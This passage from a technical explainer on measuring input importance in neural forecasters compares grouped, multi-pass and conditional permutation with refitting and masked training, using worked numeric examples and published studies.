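| Mumbai | ConvLSTM | Past rainfall | 5.79 | 8.82 |

Replacing the latest day's inputs increased the forecast error more than shuffling any one group of variables over all seven days. The two tests group the same inputs differently. Shuffling the wind leaves all seven days of rainfall, pressure and cloud cover untouched, whereas replacing a day removes every weather variable for that day.

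Replacing an older day usually made little difference, and sometimes lowered the error. Ghosh and colleagues warn that this does not mean the older days are unnecessary, because the network can use the surrounding days in place of the replaced one. Replacing the oldest four days together would better test how much the network relies on them.

One group of inputs can also substitute for another. In Bengaluru, shuffling past rainfall raised the error by about 0.32 in both networks, but versions trained without past rainfall were equally accurate on average, apparently because the other weather variables contained enough of the same information. In Delhi, past rainfall scored highest of all the groups in both networks, yet neither network forecast the city's average rainfall as well as repeating the latest day's rainfall did. As with single inputs, a high score doesn't mean that the network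 uses the group well.

The wind group had three channels and the others had one each, so the group's high rank does not mean that each wind variable matters more than humidity or pressure. The disagreement in Kolkata is weak evidence that the two designs differ. FC-LSTM's scores for pressure and wind were 0.57 and 0.46, a gap smaller than the standard deviation between shuffles for either score (0.12 and 0.15). The researchers also trained five versions of each network but scored only the one with the lowest validation error, so the results don't show whether the other four would give the same rankings.

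### Keeping the top input shuffled

Multi-pass permutation is a way to look for inputs that substitute for each other without grouping them in advance. The analyst scores every input as usual, leaves the highest-scoring one shuffled, and scores the rest again, repeating this until every input has a rank. In scikit-explain, this is the backward version. The forward version starts with every input shuffled and restores them one at a time, each time choosing the input that lowers the error most.

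Papers use the term "multi-pass" inconsistently. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* uses it for shuffling a chosen set of inputs together, which is grouped permutation.

Suppose a network receives two copies of x, each with a weight of 0.5, and an independent input v with a weight of 0.6. x and v each have a variance of 1, the forecasts are perfect, and every shuffled input is reordered in the same way.

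| Pass | Backward: input shuffled | Rise in error | Forward: input restored | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | 0.72 | First copy of x | 1.50 |
| 2 | First copy of x | 0.50 | v | 0.72 |
| 3 | Second copy of x | 1.50 | Second copy of x | 0.50 |

The backward version ranks v first, as ordinary permutation does, although x accounts for 2 of the total rise of 2.72. It reveals the overlap only in the last pass, where the second copy's score triples because the first copy can no longer substitute for it. The forward version ranks a copy of x first because restoring one copy recovers most of the signal. Reporting every pass's scores from both versions is therefore more informative than reporting only the final ranking.

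The 2024 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* describes the backward procedure as more precise than a single pass, especially with correlated variables. The example shows that the top of the ranking need not be more precise. The procedure can also produce misleading scores after an early pass has created impossible combinations. In the two-lag example, shuffling the second lag with the same reordering as the first would restore the real pairs and give the second lag a score of about −4.6.

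A full ranking of p inputs needs p(p + 1)/2 scores instead of p. For 40 inputs and ten shuffles, that is 8,201 passes through the test set, compared with 401 for ordinary permutation. Stopping after the top ten inputs takes 3,551 passes.

Testing inputs in groups or in repeated passes can't detect information that the network doesn't use. If the network gives two copies of an input weights of 1 and 0, the second copy scores zero in every pass.

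## Replacing an input realistically, or refitting without it

Shuffling or zeroing one input can inflate its importance score when the new values don't fit the other inputs. An analyst can avoid this by drawing replacement values that do fit, or by training a new model without the input. Both methods need more than the trained forecaster, a point Hooker and colleagues make in the subtitle of their 2021 paper, "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model". A third option is to train the forecaster from the start to handle missing inputs.

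### Shuffling only the part the other inputs can't predict

Conditional permutation replaces an input only with values that are plausible given the other inputs. A simple version, which Borgonovo and colleagues take from the work of Fisher and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Train a regression model to predict the input from all the other inputs, leaving out the outcome.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. The residual that remains is the part of the input that the others don't reveal.
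3. Shuffle the residuals between cases.
4. Add each case's new residual to its own prediction.
5. Run the forecaster on the resulting values and record the rise in error.

In the two-lag series, the best prediction of $y_{t-2}$ from $y_{t-1}$ is $0.95\,y_{t-1}$. If $y_{t-2}$ is 1.9 and $y_{t-1}$ is 2, the predicted $y_{t-2}$ is 1.9 and the residual is 0. Adding a residual of 0.3 from another case instead would change $y_{t-2}$ to 2.2 and the model's forecast from 1.90 to 1.63. The ordinary shuffle in the earlier example changed $y_{t-2}$ to −1 and the forecast to 4.51.

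The residuals have a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the conditional score for a correct linear model is 2β² × 0.0975 instead of 2β².

| What the analyst does | Rise in error for $y_{t-1}$ | Rise in error for $y_{t-2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the lag | 6.52 | 1.62 |
| Shuffles only its residuals | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Replaces it with its prediction from the other lag | 0.32 | 0.079 |
| Refits without it | 0.32 | 0.079 |

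The conditional scores are twice the losses from refitting. Hooker and Mentch prove that this holds for linear models fitted by least squares, apart from small estimation errors. The factor of two arises because random replacements add variance, as they did with independent inputs. Replacing the lag with its prediction is a conditional counterpart of zeroing and adds no variance. After this replacement of $y_{t-2}$, the model forecasts $1.805\,y_{t-1} - 0.9 \times 0.95\,y_{t-1} = 0.95\,y_{t-1}$, the same as the refitted model.

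Conditional permutation also nearly eliminates the gaps in score between the three networks that differed only when the latest change exceeded 1.2, because such changes are as rare after a conditional shuffle as they are in real data.

These results depend on the regression in step 1. If it used a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.95, the residuals would keep some of the predictable part and the score for $y_{t-2}$ would rise from 0.16 to 0.19. A regression that ignored $y_{t-1}$ would give the ordinary score of 1.62. An overfitted regression lowers the score, because its residuals are too small on its training cases. Fitting the regression on the training period and computing the residuals on the test period is safer.

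### Mapping each input to a normal distribution first

Shuffling residuals can still create implausible values. In the earlier example with four forecasts, the temperatures were 10°C and 14°C at 4 a.m., and 24°C and 32°C at 4 p.m. Predicting temperature from the hour gives 12°C and 28°C, which leaves residuals of −2, 2, −4 and 4. If shuffling adds an afternoon residual to the 4 a.m. prediction, the result is 8°C or 16°C, neither of which occurs at that hour in these data.

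Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate a related problem with two inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.95. After the residual shuffle, most new points lie close to the data, but some fall below 0 or above 1. To avoid this, they first convert each input to a normal scale by rank. They then predict each converted input from the others with a flexible regression, shuffle the residuals, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale.

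Suppose a temperature is higher than 90% of the readings, which corresponds to 1.28 on the normal scale. If the value predicted from the other inputs is 1.0 and the new residual is −0.5, the new value is 0.5, which corresponds to a temperature higher than 69% of the readings. The conversion back uses the ranks of real temperatures, so the result always stays within the observed range.

The new points provably follow the same distribution as the original data if the inputs have a Gaussian copula. This means that the inputs jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution after each has been converted to a normal scale. Each input can have any continuous distribution, but correlations on the normal scale must fully describe the dependence between inputs. The residuals are then independent of the other inputs, so exchanging them between cases is safe.

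The hour-of-day channels violate this assumption. Over a full day, each value of the cosine occurs with a positive and a negative sine of the same size, so the best prediction of the sine from the cosine is always zero. The residual is the whole sine, and the conditional shuffle becomes an ordinary one that creates sine and cosine pairs matching no hour. The two channels are better treated as a single input.

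A holiday flag doesn't fit either, because a variable with only two values can't be transformed to follow a normal distribution. An analyst could instead predict the probability of a holiday from the other inputs and draw a new flag with that probability.

In the housing example, the low score of 0.72 for large-plot zoning came from the residual shuffle on the normal scale. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs, artificial copies of the inputs built to have the same relations to one another as the originals. With knockoffs on the normal scale, the same input scored 54. Under their theory, the two methods should agree if the inputs follow a Gaussian copula, so this gap suggests that the assumption or the estimation failed for these data.

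In the neural network for the same data, access to highways scored about four times as high under the ordinary shuffle as under the residual shuffle. But the two methods still agreed on which inputs were most important.

### Swapping only between similar cases

The regression is harder for a forecaster because its inputs are whole series. To shuffle temperature conditionally, the analyst would have to predict all 168 readings from the other channels, then shuffle the residuals between cases while keeping each series of residuals intact. A simpler variant skips the regression and swaps whole temperature series only between cases that start at the same hour and in the same season.

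In the four-forecast example, a correct linear model that adds 1 MW per degree would have a score of 148 MW² under ordinary permutation and 20 MW² under permutation within each hour. Most of the ordinary score therefore comes from mixing night and afternoon temperatures.

Matching on hour and season preserves only part of the relation between inputs. A hot week's temperatures can still be paired with the demand history of a mild week in the same summer. Grouping the cases by average past demand as well would reduce this problem but leave fewer cases in each group. In a group of five, each case keeps its own series in a fifth of random shuffles, which lowers the score by a fifth. Rotating the series within the group by at least one place prevents this.

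### The ten-input simulation, run again

Borgonovo and colleagues tested their method on the ten-input simulation by Hooker and colleagues. They trained the same three kinds of model but scored them on new cases instead of the training data. They also computed what conditional permutation should give if the model were exactly right.

| Input | Coefficient | All inputs independent | $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlated at 0.9 |
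|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

The remaining input, $x_6$, has no effect and scores zero. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ can't change the correct scores for the other inputs, so the rise of about 5% in the lower rows is an error in the numerical estimates. An exact calculation gives 0.034 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, close to the 0.033 in the table. Each has lost four-fifths of its score because its value can mostly be predicted from the other, and each now ranks below $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large.

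Under conditional permutation, the scores from the linear models and networks nearly matched these values, while the forests' scores varied more. Under ordinary permutation, correlation raised the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ only in the forests. In the earlier study, however, the networks also often gave them higher scores than $x_9$.

The close fit of the new networks probably explains much of the difference. Their mean squared error was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so they had learned the linear rule almost perfectly where there were data. They apparently followed it elsewhere too, and a network that does so gives the same ordinary permutation scores as the linear model. The forests had an error of 0.12 and could not extend a straight line beyond their data.

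The two studies also trained their networks with different software, R in the first and Matlab in the second, which may have changed how the networks extrapolate. The earlier study also used training data for scoring, but this is a less likely cause, because shuffling fresh data would also have created unfamiliar pairs.

Hooker and Mentch reported ranks, which can exaggerate small differences. If $x_1$ scored 0.170 and $x_3$ scored 0.167 in every repetition, $x_1$ would always rank higher despite a difference of only 2%. But for $x_3$ to overtake $x_9$, its score would have to rise by 44%, from 0.167 to above 0.240. Some of the earlier networks must therefore have had substantial errors on the shuffled cases. Neither study changed the software or the training procedure alone, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

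### Which importance is the true one?

The two papers also use different standards for a correct score. Hooker and Mentch judge the scores by the model's coefficients, whereas Borgonovo and colleagues judge them by each input's unique information, meaning what it adds to the other inputs. By the second standard, an ordinary score of 0.167 for $x_1$ is five times too high even when the model is perfect.

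Hooker and Mentch don't apply the coefficient standard to the alternatives they recommend. On ten simulated datasets of 200 cases each, they tested conditional permutation, refitting without the input, refitting with it shuffled, and refitting with conditional replacements. All four methods produced broadly similar rankings, and all gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ less importance when they were correlated. Hooker and Mentch call this compensation and note that dividing by a suitable quantity can undo it. In the two-lag example, dividing the conditional score of 0.158 by the residual variance of 0.0975 recovers the ordinary score of 1.62. The correction is exact only for linear models, and it becomes unstable when the residual variance is close to zero.

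The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. The coefficient describes how the forecast responds when one input changes and the others stay fixed, while unique information describes how much accuracy depends on having that input in addition to the others. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) favour the conditional distribution for measuring information, but accept that other replacements may suit someone who wants to know how the model computes its forecasts.

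They also warn that conditional methods can make an input look important when the model doesn't use it. This can happen with Shapley values, which also remove inputs in combination, but not when an analyst replaces one input at a time, because replacing an unused input leaves every forecast unchanged. Suppose a model uses the airport thermometer and ignores one in the city that always gives the same reading. If the airport reading is removed, it can be inferred from the city reading, so the city thermometer gets half the credit.

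Conditional permutation also hides the importance of correlated inputs more than ordinary permutation does. The two thermometers predict each other perfectly, so their residuals are zero and each scores zero, whatever weights the model gives them. A single hour of temperature would score almost zero for the same reason. Grouping inputs is therefore even more important for conditional permutation, with the whole group replaced according to the inputs outside it.

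### Refitting without the input

Refitting means training a new forecaster without the input and comparing it with the full forecaster on the same test days. The difference in their accuracy measures how much this training procedure loses when only the other inputs are available.

Another version keeps the input but shuffles it in the training data before refitting. The new model has as many inputs as the old one, which makes the two easier to compare statistically, and it learns to ignore the shuffled input. For linear models, shuffling the input and removing it give about the same loss. As stated, Hooker and Mentch's theorem gives shuffling twice the loss of removal, but their proof implies that the losses are equal, because the new model gives the shuffled input a weight close to zero.

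The main objection to refitting is that it evaluates new models, not the one in use. In the example of the two matching weather stations, refitting gives the airport thermometer a score of zero, yet the original network would fail badly if that thermometer broke. This objection is serious if the score is meant to explain or monitor a deployed forecaster, but matters much less if the forecaster will be retrained anyway.

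Random variation between training runs is another problem. If a network's error has a standard deviation of 6 MW between runs, the difference between one full and one reduced network has a standard deviation of 8.5 MW, which would hide a real 5 MW increase in error. Averaging five runs of each lowers that standard deviation to 3.8 MW but requires the additional training described earlier. Conditional permutation avoids this noise because it keeps the forecaster fixed, and the extra model it needs is usually much smaller.

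#### An earlier comparison of shuffling, zeroing and refitting

Bladen and Cutler (2024), in *Assessing agreement between permutation and dropout variable importance methods*, compared these approaches on simulated data with linear regression and random forests. They shuffled each input or set it to zero, its central value, either in the validation data with the model fixed or in the training data before refitting. They scored each input by the square root of the relative rise in error, which puts the scores on the same scale as regression coefficients.

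With six independent inputs and little noise, all the scores were almost perfectly correlated. In the next simulation, four of the twelve inputs had correlations of 0.95 with one another, and the scores split into two groups. For the linear model, the scores from shuffling and zeroing without refitting followed the coefficients, with correlations of about 1.00. The scores from both kinds of refitting followed the t-statistics, which compare each coefficient with its uncertainty. Correlations between the two groups were only about 0.7. The forests showed nearly the same split.

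Fixed-model scores and refitting disagree because the linked inputs are strongly correlated. One linked input has a coefficient of 5, but the other three predict all but 6.6% of its variance, so refitting without it raises the squared error by only about 25 × 0.066 = 1.7. Refitting without an independent input with a coefficient of 2 raises it by 4. Refitting therefore ranks the independent input higher, while fixed-model scores rank the linked input higher.

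In these simulations, whether the model was refitted mattered far more than whether the input was shuffled or zeroed. That is good evidence for linear responses, but Bladen and Cutler tested no neural networks or time series. Correlation also doesn't show whether one method gives scores twice as large as another. And theory predicts that shuffling and zeroing will agree in linear simulations with centred inputs, like theirs.

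### Training the forecaster with masked inputs

A forecasting model can learn to work without some of its inputs. During training, the program hides randomly chosen channels or stretches of time, fills the gaps with zeros and marks them in a missing-data mask. To find how much temperature matters, for example, the analyst marks that channel as missing in the test cases and measures the rise in error. The model was trained on such gaps, and the mask distinguishes the zeros from real readings.

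Covert and colleagues prove that, if the network learns the best possible forecast for every pattern of missing inputs, its forecast without an input equals the average of its full forecasts over the conditional distribution of that input. In the two-lag example, such a network would forecast $0.95\,y_{t-1}$ when $y_{t-2}$ is missing, and its error would rise by 0.079, the same as after refitting. One training run would provide these scores for every channel and every group of channels.

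The proof requires values to be hidden independently of the data. If training hid temperature mainly during storms, the network could learn that a missing temperature means a storm, and the score would include that effect.

Training with gaps also requires a network flexible enough to change how it uses the remaining inputs. In the two-lag example, the weight on $y_{t-1}$ has to fall from 1.805 to 0.95 when $y_{t-2}$ is missing. A linear model with fixed weights can't do this. If training hid $y_{t-2}$ in half the cases, the best fixed weights would be about 1.03 and −0.16. The error would be 0.078 with both lags present and 0.103 with $y_{t-2}$ missing, so the score would be only 0.026. Masking would make the error on complete inputs four times as large and make the lag look less important. A neural network can adapt much better, but it's still worth checking that training with gaps hasn't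 reduced its accuracy on complete inputs.

Deleting inputs can increase a model's forecast error even if the model was trained with gaps. Meyer and colleagues trained t0-alpha with randomly hidden stretches of 32 to 512 time steps and a missing-data mask, then deleted parts of the history in 12 test datasets. Deleting half of the history multiplied the forecast error by 1.31 when the missing points were scattered and by 1.28 when they formed blocks. Deleting three quarters raised these factors to 1.56 and 1.42. Some of this increase comes from losing information that no model could recover, and some may come from imperfect handling of gaps. Chronos-2's error increased less under the same deletions, by factors of 1.18 and 1.11 when half the history was missing, but it could also use related series to fill in for the missing values.

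During training, stretches are hidden only in the series t0 forecasts, not in covariates such as temperature, so marking a whole temperature channel as missing could still give the model an input unlike those it was trained on. Omitting the channel is probably a fairer test, because many of the training series had no covariates.

Masked training doesn't solve the problem of shared information. If one of two identical thermometers is masked, the network can use the other, so each scores zero unless the analyst masks both. Masked training also can't measure the importance of inputs in a forecaster that is already in use and was trained without masks, because retraining produces a different model.

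Covert and colleagues describe a surrogate, a second network that learns to reproduce the original model's forecasts when some inputs are hidden. With squared error, the best possible surrogate gives the average of the original forecasts over the conditional distribution of the hidden inputs given the visible ones. The original model stays unchanged, and the analyst trains only one extra network. Because the surrogate will also make errors, the analyst should first check that it matches the original model when no inputs are hidden, then compare the surrogate's own forecasts with and without temperature.
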